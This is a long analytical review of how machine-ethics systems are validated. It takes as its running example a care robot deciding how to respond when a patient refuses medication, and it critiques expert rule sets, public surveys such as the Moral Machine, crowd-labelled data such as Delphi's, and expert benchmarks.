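The referent has the same three rules for estimating risk, but its rules for choosing an action also include the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which can be low, medium or high. The robot should accept the refusal only if the risk and the long-term consequences are both low (certainty factor 0.70). It should try again later if the risk is medium, or if the risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high (0.80). If the risk is high, it should try again now (0.95).

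The addition matters for blood pressure tablets, for example. A clear-headed patient with a moderate condition may come to little harm this week if she skips her tablets, but skipping them for years could lead to a stroke. The robot accepts her refusal under the original rules but comes back later under the experts' rules.

The referent also contains two test cases, each with a conclusion that must be true to a degree above 0.70. In the first, the patient is severely ill to degree 0.9 and in a bad mental condition to degree 0.8, and the conclusion is "the risk is high". In the second, she is moderately ill to degree 0.9, in a good mental condition to degree 0.8, and faces medium long-term consequences to degree 0.8, and the conclusion is "try again later".

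### The static check

Dyoub and Lisi first look for semantic incompleteness, or missing parts. In this static check, they compare the model's factors, risk levels, actions and rules with the referent's. They find that the model lacks the long-term consequences and the experts' rule for trying again later. They add both and call the revised model semantically complete with respect to the referent.

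Adding them isn't enough, because the original rule for accepting a refusal whenever the risk is low would still apply to the patient with the blood pressure tablets. That rule has to change too, and Dyoub and Lisi seem to have changed it, since all six certainty factors they list for the revised model are the referent's own.

The static check can find only omissions that the experts have thought of. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a similar dilemma in assisted living, where a robot notices that a resident hasn't taken her medicine. The robot can offer a follow-up reminder or immediately report the missed dose to a care worker elsewhere. If the referent had included reporting, the static check would have found the fuzzy model incomplete for lacking it. The referent doesn't show whether Dyoub and Lisi's experts considered this option and rejected it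 or never thought of it.

### The dynamic check

Dyoub and Lisi next do a dynamic check, running the revised rules on the two test cases to look for semantic incorrectness, or wrong outputs.

The severely ill patient passes. The lower of her two degrees is 0.8, and the rule for high risk has a factor of 0.9, so "the risk is high" holds to degree

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72,

which is above 0.70. The result isn't much of an achievement, because the original model already had this rule with this factor. It would have passed too.

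The decision for the moderately ill patient depends on two rules. In the first, her present condition implies low risk with a factor of 0.80, so "the risk is low" holds to degree min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.64. In the second, low risk and medium long-term consequences imply "try again later", also with a factor of 0.80. Dyoub and Lisi report a final result of 0.64 and, because this is below 0.70, conclude that the model contains semantic errors that need correcting.

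However, 0.64 is the degree to which the risk is low. To get the degree for "try again later", their own formula requires a second multiplication, which they leave out:

min(0.64, 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.512.

The patient fails either way, so the slip doesn't change the verdict. But no patient could pass, because the experts' rules can't bring "try again later" above 0.64 and their test case requires more than 0.70. If a patient is moderately ill, clear-headed and facing medium long-term consequences, all to degree 1, the first rule gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which matches the published result only by coincidence. The only other route to "try again later" goes through medium risk and gives at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

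Neither the 0.512 nor these upper limits appear in the paper. They come from applying its formula to its printed factors.

The revised model has the experts' own rules and factors, so it can't have failed by departing from them. The dynamic check has revealed a conflict within the referent, between the rules and one of the test cases. To make the model pass, Dyoub and Lisi would have to give up something the experts supplied.

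The experts could remove the conflict by lowering the required value to 0.5. They could instead raise the two certainty factors, for example to 0.94 each, so that their product exceeds the 0.875 needed for this patient. Dyoub and Lisi's framework also allows a single rule that leads directly from the patient's condition to the action, so the experts could write one and give it a factor above 0.875.

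The formula may instead be at fault. An experienced nurse might be only fairly sure that this patient's risk is low, and only fairly sure that low risk with medium long-term consequences calls for another attempt, yet be very sure that someone should ask this patient again. She may have met many similar patients without ever reasoning through the intermediate step. The test case would then be the better record of her judgement, and multiplying the factors would misrepresent it. The arithmetic shows that something has to change, but the builders would have to go back to the experts to find out what.

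The other actions have upper limits too. "Accept" can reach at most 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while "try again now" can reach 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Dyoub and Lisi don't specify how the robot should choose when several rules apply at once, but if it took the action with the highest degree, these limits would favour insistence. For a patient in an average mental condition whose illness is medium and high to the same degree, 0.5, "try again later" gets 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 and "try again now" gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.43. Both descriptions of her illness fit equally well, but the robot would press her at once because the experts were more certain of the rules about high risk. It isn't obvious that greater certainty about a rule should make a robot more insistent with a patient who falls between two rules.

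Builders can run the referent's rules on the referent's own test cases before testing any model, which would have caught the failed test case earlier. The search for structural errors would miss this conflict, which lies in the numbers rather than in how the rules fit together.

### What is missing about the experts

Dyoub and Lisi write that they discussed their referent with domain experts. They don't say how many experts they consulted, what the experts' professions were, how they chose them or whether the experts agreed.

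This makes the conflict hard to interpret. Dyoub and Lisi mostly refer to "experts" in the plural, but they attribute the values in the test cases to "the domain expert". If one person supplied both the rules and the values, that person's judgements are inconsistent, and the builders could ask him or her to reconsider. If one expert wrote the rules and another set the values, the referent may combine the judgements of two people who disagree, and asking either of them to be more consistent wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

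The model may also not be fully independent of the referent. Their rules for estimating risk are identical, including the certainty factors. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose the same three numbers, so one set was probably copied from the other or both came from the same people. If so, agreement on those rules is poor evidence that they are right.

Dyoub and Lisi offer the case as an illustration. They had programmed only the part that assesses risk, and they leave more complex cases, real-world experiments and the construction of referents to future work. The illustration works because the static check finds an omission that could matter to patients, but it gives no reason yet to trust a robot that follows these rules.

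### What a lay survey would add

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, asked the public about a harsher version of the case. They first interviewed 30 care home residents in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97, who worried mainly about autonomy and trust. Then, in four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, they described a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The nurse was either a human or an advanced robot, and either obeyed the order or respected the refusal.

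Participants were more accepting of nurses, whether human or robot, who respected the refusal. They found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human nurse. These results held when Laakasuo and colleagues varied how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient died afterwards of an unrelated cause, and whether the whole chain of command was automated.

This is fairly strong evidence that the public wouldn't want the robot to use force. But force isn't one of the three actions open to Dyoub and Lisi's robot. The main question in their test case is whether the robot should come back later, and the experiments compared only two options, giving in to the patient and overpowering her.

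A survey by Vanderelst and Willems comes closer because it covered several possible responses to a patient who refuses medication. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people generally found it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy, but that their ratings depended on the kind of violation and on the patient's illness. The violations ranged from repeating the request to giving the medicine by force. Most people would probably let the robot ask a second time, and they may well agree with the experts that it can press harder when more is at stake.

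Builders could in principle use a survey to fill in the whole referent. With three levels each of severity, mental condition and long-term consequences, there are 27 kinds of patient to ask about. But the results would be shares of respondents, not degrees of truth. If 70 per cent of people think the robot should come back later, that doesn't make coming back later right to degree 0.7, because the 70 per cent may think it entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. Before the survey, Vanderelst and Willems suggested that if answers varied widely, users might have to tune their robots substantially before deployment. A single average would hide the need for this tuning.

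### What the law of informed consent would add

Informed consent requires clinicians to tell patients about the treatments on offer, the alternatives and what is likely to happen if they refuse. In I.M. Matters (2014), a publication of the American College of Physicians, the physician Michael Green writes that any adult with decision-making capacity has the right to refuse any medical intervention, even if the physician thinks the decision is a bad one. The college's ethics manual also states that a patient's decisions must be voluntary and uncoerced.

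A competent patient's right to refuse means that the robot may not force the medicine on her. Nor may it get around that right by hiding the medicine in her food. NICE, which issues guidelines for health and social care in England, tells home care workers never to give medicines covertly without clear authorisation in the care plan, in line with the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

The right to refuse gives less guidance on the robot's actual choice. Broadview Press' *Bioethics* calls informed consent "negative in orientation", because it lets a competent patient turn treatment down but doesn't entitle her to insist on a treatment. The right likewise rules out some actions without ranking the rest. Accepting the refusal respects the right, and making one polite request an hour later presumably does too. Both the original and revised models would therefore pass a validation against the right to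 refuse, although they treat the patient with the blood pressure tablets differently.

Professional guidance does address whether to ask again. NICE advises care workers to consider waiting a short while before offering the medicine again, and to ask about other reasons for the refusal, such as pain. PrescQIPP's guidance for UK care homes likewise suggests that returning after a short interval may reduce refusals without affecting the right to refuse. Both are close to the experts' "try again later". But they are recommendations, not statutes, and they rest largely on professional experience, so a builder who cites them as the legal standard for asking again is largely relying on expert judgement.

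According to the guidance, a second attempt also shouldn't simply repeat the first. UConn's (2020) training material for pharmacists gives the example of a vegan who refuses a medicine containing animal products but might accept an alternative without them. In *When refusal of care endangers patient safety*, the physician Joseph Carrese similarly advises colleagues to treat a refusal as a starting point for exploring the disagreement. Dyoub and Lisi's robot has no input for the patient's reasons, so it could offer the vegan the same medicine every hour.

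The law and the fuzzy rules also treat the patient's state of mind differently. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, the first step after any refusal is to determine whether the patient has capacity, meaning that she can process the information and reach a decision in line with her own beliefs and values. If she has capacity, her refusal stands, however ill she is. In the fuzzy rules, her mental condition is only one factor in the risk of harm, and even a good mental condition can't get her refusal accepted when her illness is severe. A bad mental condition also differs from a lack of capacity, since a patient may be miserable and anxious but still understand what she is refusing.

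This difference becomes serious when the robot keeps asking. For a severely ill patient with a clear mind, both the original rules and the experts' rules choose "try again later", and if nothing changes, they choose it again after every refusal. She is still free to refuse one more request, but by the twentieth she may swallow the pill just to make the robot go away, and it is then doubtful that her decision is voluntary. A human nurse would probably have stopped long before, if only because other patients were waiting. PrescQIPP suggests that continual refusal may be a reason for a doctor to review the medicine or try a different form of it, and NICE lists a refusal among the concerns that care workers should raise with their employer. Both responses bring in another person, which none of Dyoub and Lisi's three actions does.

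## Surveys and crowd-labelled data as measures of folk morality

Suppose the care robot's builders want to know whether the public would let it come back an hour after a patient refuses her medicine. They have to choose respondents, write cases, collect verdicts and combine the verdicts into an answer for each case.

Seth Baum (not the Baum who wrote with Slavkovik) divides the decisions involved in basing an AI's ethics on society's views into standing, measurement and aggregation in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He suggests that some designers turn to public opinion to avoid making ethical choices themselves. But they can't leave these decisions to the machine, because it needs the answers before it can learn what society thinks. Democracies face the same problem. Women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them, and an earlier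 decision had settled that only men would vote on the question.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to measure folk morality for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 of these dilemmas. One is completely random. The other 12 include two for each of six attributes of the characters, which are gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. In each of these 12, the software also varies which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside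 the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

Because so many factors vary at once, a single click reveals little about any one of them. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculate how much more often visitors spared characters with one feature than characters with the other, averaging over the other factors. For age, the difference in probability is 0.49. If a young group faces an old group and exactly one survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that 75 per cent of people think cars should favour the young, because some visitors may have spared the young only when the older group was jaywalking.

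The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with German guidelines that prohibit distinctions by age. Preferences for sparing pedestrians and for not swerving were weak.

Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries by their answers into three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. Visitors from Eastern countries, such as Japan and Indonesia, had a much weaker preference for the young. Those from Southern countries, mostly in Latin America, had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Differences within the sample were smaller. Among the 492,921 visitors who described themselves in an optional survey, no preference reversed direction with age, gender, income, education,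 politics or religion.

### Standing

Anyone who found the Moral Machine website and wanted to play could have their answers counted. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors selected themselves, and they advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. A larger sample recruited the same way wouldn't solve this problem, since it would also consist of people who wanted to play. The countries in the cluster analysis contributed between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so simply pooling the responses would give the country with the most respondents over 4,000 times the weight of the country with the fewest.

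Awad and colleagues defend the data by pointing out that the clusters match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. This is good evidence that the responses aren't just noise, but weaker evidence about people who never visited the site.

Even if a builder recruits a more representative sample, some people will be excluded from it. For their main study in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matching each population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647, over a fifth, for failing at least one of three attention checks. One check asked participants to set one slider to 15, a second slider to a larger multiple of ten, and a third to a higher number than the second. Excluding careless answers makes sense, but this check may also exclude people who have trouble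 with arithmetic or with using a mouse, as many of a care robot's patients will.

Baum asks who should count, a question that arises before sampling begins. Surveys of adults leave out future generations, animals and everyone under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population. His main example is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants. The occupants want to arrive quickly, so if only they count, the car will tend to drive fast. Everyone else would be better off if the car saved energy, and in one study the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13 per cent depending on their programming.

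The care robot's builders could survey the public, the patients or the patients' families. The public may be the wrong choice if most people in the sample have never depended on someone else for their medicine.

### Measurement and the missing option

Elicitation is how researchers draw judgements from people, including the wording of the questions, the answer options and the setting. It starts with the choice of cases. The Moral Machine varied gender and social status but not race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. If the designers leave race out because a car shouldn't consider it, they are applying a moral standard they didn't get from the respondents. One could then ask why the same standard doesn't exclude gender.

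Bigman and Gray objected that visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one group or the other and couldn't say that the car should ignore the difference between them. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to two versions of a simpler survey, which asked about one feature at a time. In the first version, participants had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The second version added the option of treating both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent chose it.

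In their published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which made the third more attractive. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it equally accurately. Bigman and Gray had tested similar wording in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. But 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. The majority changed only on lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

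Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After a session, visitors could adjust a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters. The settings for age clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted equal treatment.

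The two teams largely agree about gender, fitness and status, but disagree about age. The slider data don't settle the disagreement, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices just made, rather than at the midpoint. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among visitors who had moved each slider, but those visitors may still have stopped too close to the starting point.

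A builder has to decide whether to use people's explicit answers or their forced choices. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car's record of her driving would suggest that she wants speed, but if the car asked her how she ought to drive, her answer would suggest that she wants to save energy. Either could be taken as her real view. Explicit answers seem better for a rule that a machine will apply to everyone, because people can see the rule they are endorsing. Forced choices are more useful for showing how people trade one consideration against another, and perhaps for exposing biases that they would disown.

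### The same people on another day

Most surveys ask each question once, on the assumption that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how many dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. After dropouts, 19 of 30 participants remained in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

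When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On pairs that divided the group, they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 14 per cent of the time, according to the results for each pair (the abstract says 10 to 18). Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered consistently on all six pairs.

These figures may overstate how consistent people are. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a participant gave their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. Someone who answered by tossing a coin in each of ten sessions would score about 62 per cent on average.

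Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients had nearly equal priority by Boerstler and colleagues' estimates. This suggests that people had a fairly stable view of what matters but found some cases too close to decide easily.

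Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 to 83 per cent of all possible pairs, depending on the type of model, while models of two different people agreed on 73 to 78 per cent. The two ranges are close, but part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the modelling itself. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the models of different sessions agreed only about 89 per cent of the time.

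The study concerns individuals, and one might hope that their lapses cancel out in a large survey. Whether they do depends on who wavers. Suppose 55 per cent of people usually think the care robot should come back later and 45 per cent usually think it should accept the refusal. If everyone departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, the survey will record

0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 0.14 = 0.536,

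or about 54 per cent for coming back, so the majority shrinks but survives. But if those in favour of coming back waver 20 per cent of the time and the others never do, the survey will record 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44, and the majority will appear to be on the other side.

Active learning, in which a program chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers, can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but it won't necessarily help. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that its effectiveness depends on what designers assume about people's preferences, and that designers should consider how much answers are likely to vary before using it.

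### Aggregation

If the public ranks all three of the robot's options, a majority vote may not produce a winner. Suppose one person prefers accepting the refusal, then coming back later, then insisting now. A second prefers coming back, then insisting, then accepting, and a third prefers insisting, then accepting, then coming back. Accepting beats coming back, coming back beats insisting, and insisting beats accepting, each by two votes to one. Baum discusses this paradox, which Condorcet described in 1785. Considering how strongly each person feels is one way to resolve it, but that requires measuring strength of feeling and comparing it between people.

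Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues combined 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has said that the website's original purpose was purely descriptive. But he was a member of this team, which wanted to use the data to automate a car's decisions. They meant the system as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

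The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women would be affected and whether they are passengers. From a visitor's choices it estimates a weight for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives each outcome a score for that visitor. The model allows for some randomness, so the chance that the visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is

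Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β is the visitor's list of weights and Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues then average the weights of all 1.3 million visitors, and the car chooses the outcome that scores highest on the average weights. In the terms that Baum and Slavkovik use, each visitor's weights do the moral aggregation and the averaging does the social aggregation.

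Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once a single model of this kind represents society, the same outcome would win under most common voting rules. But the theorem applies only after people's preferences have been averaged, and averaging is itself a rule for combining them, so the choice of rule can still change the result. Suppose two visitors favour outcome A by 0.2 each and a third favours outcome B by 1. A wins a majority vote by two to one, but the average difference is (0.2 + 0.2 − 1) / 3 = −0.2, so the car chooses B. The third visitor outweighs the other two because a large difference in this model means that she chooses consistently. Weighting people by consistency may be defensible, but the visitors never agreed to it.

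The paper reports an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for choices between two outcomes, falling to 95.1 per cent for choices among ten. These figures measure how often the averaged model agrees with a vote among the individual models, which Noothigattu and colleagues had estimated from the same data. They don't measure agreement with the public, because the researchers say they don't know which outcome the actual voters would have chosen together. The test shows that averaging the models loses little, but it doesn't show that the models are good. It wouldn't detect the problem with the three visitors either, because a vote among their models also goes to B once it includes the randomness.

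The individual models are probably rough, because each visitor made only about 14 choices on average and the system had to estimate 23 weights from them. In a simulation with artificial voters, models based on 30 choices each picked the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time, rising to 92.4 per cent with 100 choices. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise cancels out. They also describe a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped to decide who should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike the simulation, this project tested the models against real people's choices, and the participants were familiar with the problem.

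### Delphi and its crowdworkers

Delphi, a neural network that judges situations described in ordinary language, learned from judgements that other researchers had already collected. Liwei Jiang and colleagues compiled 1.7 million of them into the Commonsense Norm Bank, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The judgements came from four datasets covering social norms, commonsense moral judgements, short moral stories, and social biases such as racism and sexism. Crowdworkers, who label data online for pay, had supplied the verdicts, and Jiang and colleagues left them unchanged. Delphi's training data therefore reflects decisions that earlier teams made, for other projects, about whom to ask and how.

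*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) puts Delphi's accuracy at about 92 per cent, measured against human answers. Jiang and colleagues tested it on new items from the Norm Bank, which also supplied its training data. A high score therefore shows that Delphi could predict what crowdworkers would say about situations much like those it had learned from, but not that the crowdworkers were right or that people elsewhere would agree with them. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy* also reports that Delphi had trouble with very unfamiliar situations and with legal limits, as when a driver in a hurry runs a red light, and that how common a phrase was in its training data could affect its answers.

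The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgment through the Delphi experiment*, which *Black Box Deployed* (2025) cites. By then general-purpose language models were answering the same kinds of question without a Norm Bank, and researchers had begun to compare those models with people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares both their verdicts and their reasons.

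### When the public splits 55 to 45

Delphi's score, like most accuracy scores, is calculated as if each case had one correct label. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, but badly for the care robot if 55 per cent of the public think it should come back later and 45 per cent think it should accept the refusal.

The label may be unreliable. If 55 per cent of people favour "come back later" and a majority of three randomly chosen crowdworkers decides the label, it will be "come back later" with probability 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.57. In more than four datasets out of ten, the label would be the answer that most people reject. Even with 100 respondents, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that most of them favoured accepting the refusal.

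Even with a perfectly accurate survey, there are several ways to score a model. A language model can give different answers when researchers ask it the same question repeatedly, so they can compare its spread of answers with the public's. A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares, which is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Four possible models would score as follows:

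| Model's answers | Agreement with the majority's verdict | Agreement with a randomly chosen person | Distance from the public's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "come back later" | 100% | 55% | 0.45 |
| "Come back later" 55% of the time | 55% | 50.5% | 0 |
| "Come back later" 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Always "accept the refusal" | 0% | 45% | 0.55 |

If 45 per cent of the public hold the minority view on a question, scoring against the majority gives the best score to a model that always states the majority view. Scoring against individual people's answers also favours that model, though less strongly, because any one person is more likely to hold the majority view. Only measuring the distance between the model's spread of answers and the public's rewards a model for reproducing the disagreement. This measure also rates a model that always gives the majority view as almost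 as bad as one that always gives the minority view, which seems right when the public is almost evenly divided.

The appropriate score depends on what the machine is for. An adviser that tells a nurse what the public thinks should report that people are divided, and the distance between its answers and the public's is a good test of whether it does. A robot at the bedside has to either accept a patient's refusal or not. It could match the public perfectly by accepting 45 per cent of refusals at random, but then two patients in the same condition would get different treatment for no reason. The builders might let the majority decide, or let each patient choose in advance how often the robot may ask. They can use the distribution of public answers to work out how many people each policy would disappoint, but not to decide which policy to adopt.

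A close match can also hide a problem with standing. Suppose the 55 per cent comes from two countries of equal size, where 90 per cent of people in one and 20 per cent in the other favour coming back. A model that outputs "come back later" 55 per cent of the time has a distance of 0 from the pooled answers but 0.35 from each country's answers.

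## Tests of machine verdicts against expert verdicts

The care robot's builders might consult experts instead of surveying the public. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, rejected surveys as a source of correct answers for a program that advises hospitals, because a broad survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They also rejected court judgments, which depend partly on factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and chose the kind of decision that a clinical ethics committee makes. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue more generally for turning to experts because ethics takes a lot of study and experience.

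Expert panels are much smaller than surveys. Several of the tests below used only four or five people, so one person's answers can change the result.

### From a panel to a benchmark

To build a benchmark from expert judgement, researchers choose the experts and the cases, collect each expert's verdicts, decide how to handle disagreements and then score the machine. How they do each step can raise or lower the score, even if the machine stays the same.

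Almost any machine will do well if the cases are easy. IEAI's *METHAD*, a project page from a research institute in Munich, describes a plan to use hospital situations where people already agree on what is permissible, and then to test Meier and colleagues' program on new but similar ones. This avoids arguments about the right answer but leaves out the cases where a hospital would most want advice.

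The experts should answer independently of one another and of the machine. More than one answer may be acceptable, so an expert who is asked whether the machine's answer is acceptable will probably agree with it more often than one who answers unaided.

When experts disagree, the builders can ask them to discuss the case until they agree, or they can record the disagreement. Tolmeijer and colleagues did both when they sorted the papers in their survey by ethical theory. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each paper and discussed their differences over several rounds, but they couldn't agree on four papers, which they labelled "Ambiguous". They then sent their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The survey team changed six features in four papers as a result, so outside review can evidently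 catch errors that remain after assessors reach a consensus.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Some early programs didn't give verdicts, so their builders couldn't evaluate them just by counting matches with experts' verdicts. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes one such program, Truth-Teller, which compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, has to decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old.

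The program first matches the reasons in the two cases. Fairness gives both men a reason to speak up, and both would benefit from staying silent. The program then adjusts the strength of each reason to fit the circumstances. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because a client places great trust in a lawyer. But Terry would set an example of honesty for children, his team's advantage from silence is probably small, and his reasons for telling the truth are unselfish, whereas Victor partly hopes to earn goodwill. Finally, the program writes an argument that Victor has the stronger case for honesty, then an argument that Terry does.

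Five professional ethicists scored the program's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, a format that researchers have since used with language models. Random selection stops the builders from showing only the program's best work. Grading the comparisons also tests reasoning, which counting matching verdicts can't do. However, a good grade doesn't necessarily mean that the grader agrees, because a grader can find an argument reasonable that they probably wouldn't have made themselves.

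SIROCCO, McLaren's later program for engineering ethics, predicts which past cases and which provisions of the engineers' professional code are relevant to a new dilemma. McLaren tested it on decisions of an engineering ethics board. A test like this needs to measure both the share of the board's citations that the program finds and the share of the program's suggestions that the board cited. A program could get a perfect score on the first measure alone by suggesting the entire code. If the board cited four provisions and the program suggested six, including three of the board's, it would score 75 per cent on the first measure and 50 per cent on the second.

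Anderson and Anderson (2014) point out in *GenEth* that SIROCCO makes no judgments of its own. Even if it found exactly the provisions the board cited, the engineer would still have to decide what to do. SIROCCO's stored cases also came from the board that supplied the test, so good results would show only that it can predict what the board would cite, much as Delphi predicts the answers of its crowdworkers. Such predictions would still be useful to an engineer who has to answer to that board.

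### MedEthEx and the ethical Turing test

MedEthEx, the program from which Dyoub and Lisi adapted their dilemma about refused medicine, does give verdicts, using general rules it learned from training cases. Its builders wanted those rules to be acceptable to biomedical ethicists. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. The program treats his decision as less than fully autonomous, because he may not foresee the consequences, and advises the nurse to try again to change his mind.

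According to Nallur, MedEthEx was a proof of concept that nobody tested with human users. Meier and colleagues note that the original version handled only one type of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses beneficial treatment and staff must either accept the decision or challenge it.

GenEth, by two of the same builders, is a more general tool for extracting principles from ethicists' verdicts. For each case, an ethicist rates how far two possible actions satisfy or violate certain duties, then says which action is better. In one case, a driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. If the car takes control, that action scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. The scores are reversed if it leaves the driver in charge. The ethicist prefers taking control. The program then looks for the most general rule that agrees with all the ethicist's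 verdicts. If two cases have the same ratings but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a missing duty or rate the actions more finely.

Anderson and Anderson developed the ethical Turing test to evaluate the resulting rules. They present the same dilemmas to the machine and to an ethicist, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though they don't specify the number. The test measures agreement with the ethicist, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

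Five ethicists took part, including the project's own, whom Anderson and Anderson call Ethicist 1. The dilemmas concerned medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The paper reports 28 questions in each domain, but its totals only make sense if there were 28 altogether. The five ethicists therefore gave 140 answers, of which 123, or about 88 per cent, matched the system's. Ethicist 1 agreed with it on all 28 questions, two of the others on 25 each, another on 24 and the last on 21.

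About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its rules. Because the program only accepts rules that fit every training case, its answers to those questions were the ones the project had given it. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that Ethicist 1's agreement with these answers is no evidence about the machine. If an outside ethicist agrees with them, that shows agreement between two people. Only the remaining 40 per cent of the questions tested whether the rules carry over to new cases.

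The most contested domain, and the one closest to the care robot's dilemma, was that of a health worker deciding whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson are not very worried by this, because they think builders are less likely to use autonomous systems for such sensitive decisions. But Dyoub and Lisi have since proposed a robot that would make almost exactly this kind of decision.

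### METHAD

METHAD, a program by Meier and colleagues, covers more kinds of dilemma. Its 69 cases include abortion, treatment of minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. A user enters up to twenty facts about a case, such as how much the treatment would extend the patient's life and whether the patient can make decisions. These feed into a network of 21 linked nodes, three of which stand for doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. The program learns how strong each link should be by trying random sets of strengths, keeping those whose outputs are closest to the correct answers, and combining and varying them. Its output runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

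Where textbooks suggested an answer, Meier and colleagues treated it as correct. Otherwise, they used the decision that the ethics team at their own institute thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely make. The researchers concede that even real committee decisions aren't morally objective, and say they aim to replicate the recommendations such committees typically issue.

The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the other third, repeating this so that each third served once as the test set. Because learning involves chance, they trained ten versions of the program on each division of the cases. With any output of 0.5 or more counted as approval, the program agreed with the correct answers in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of test cases.

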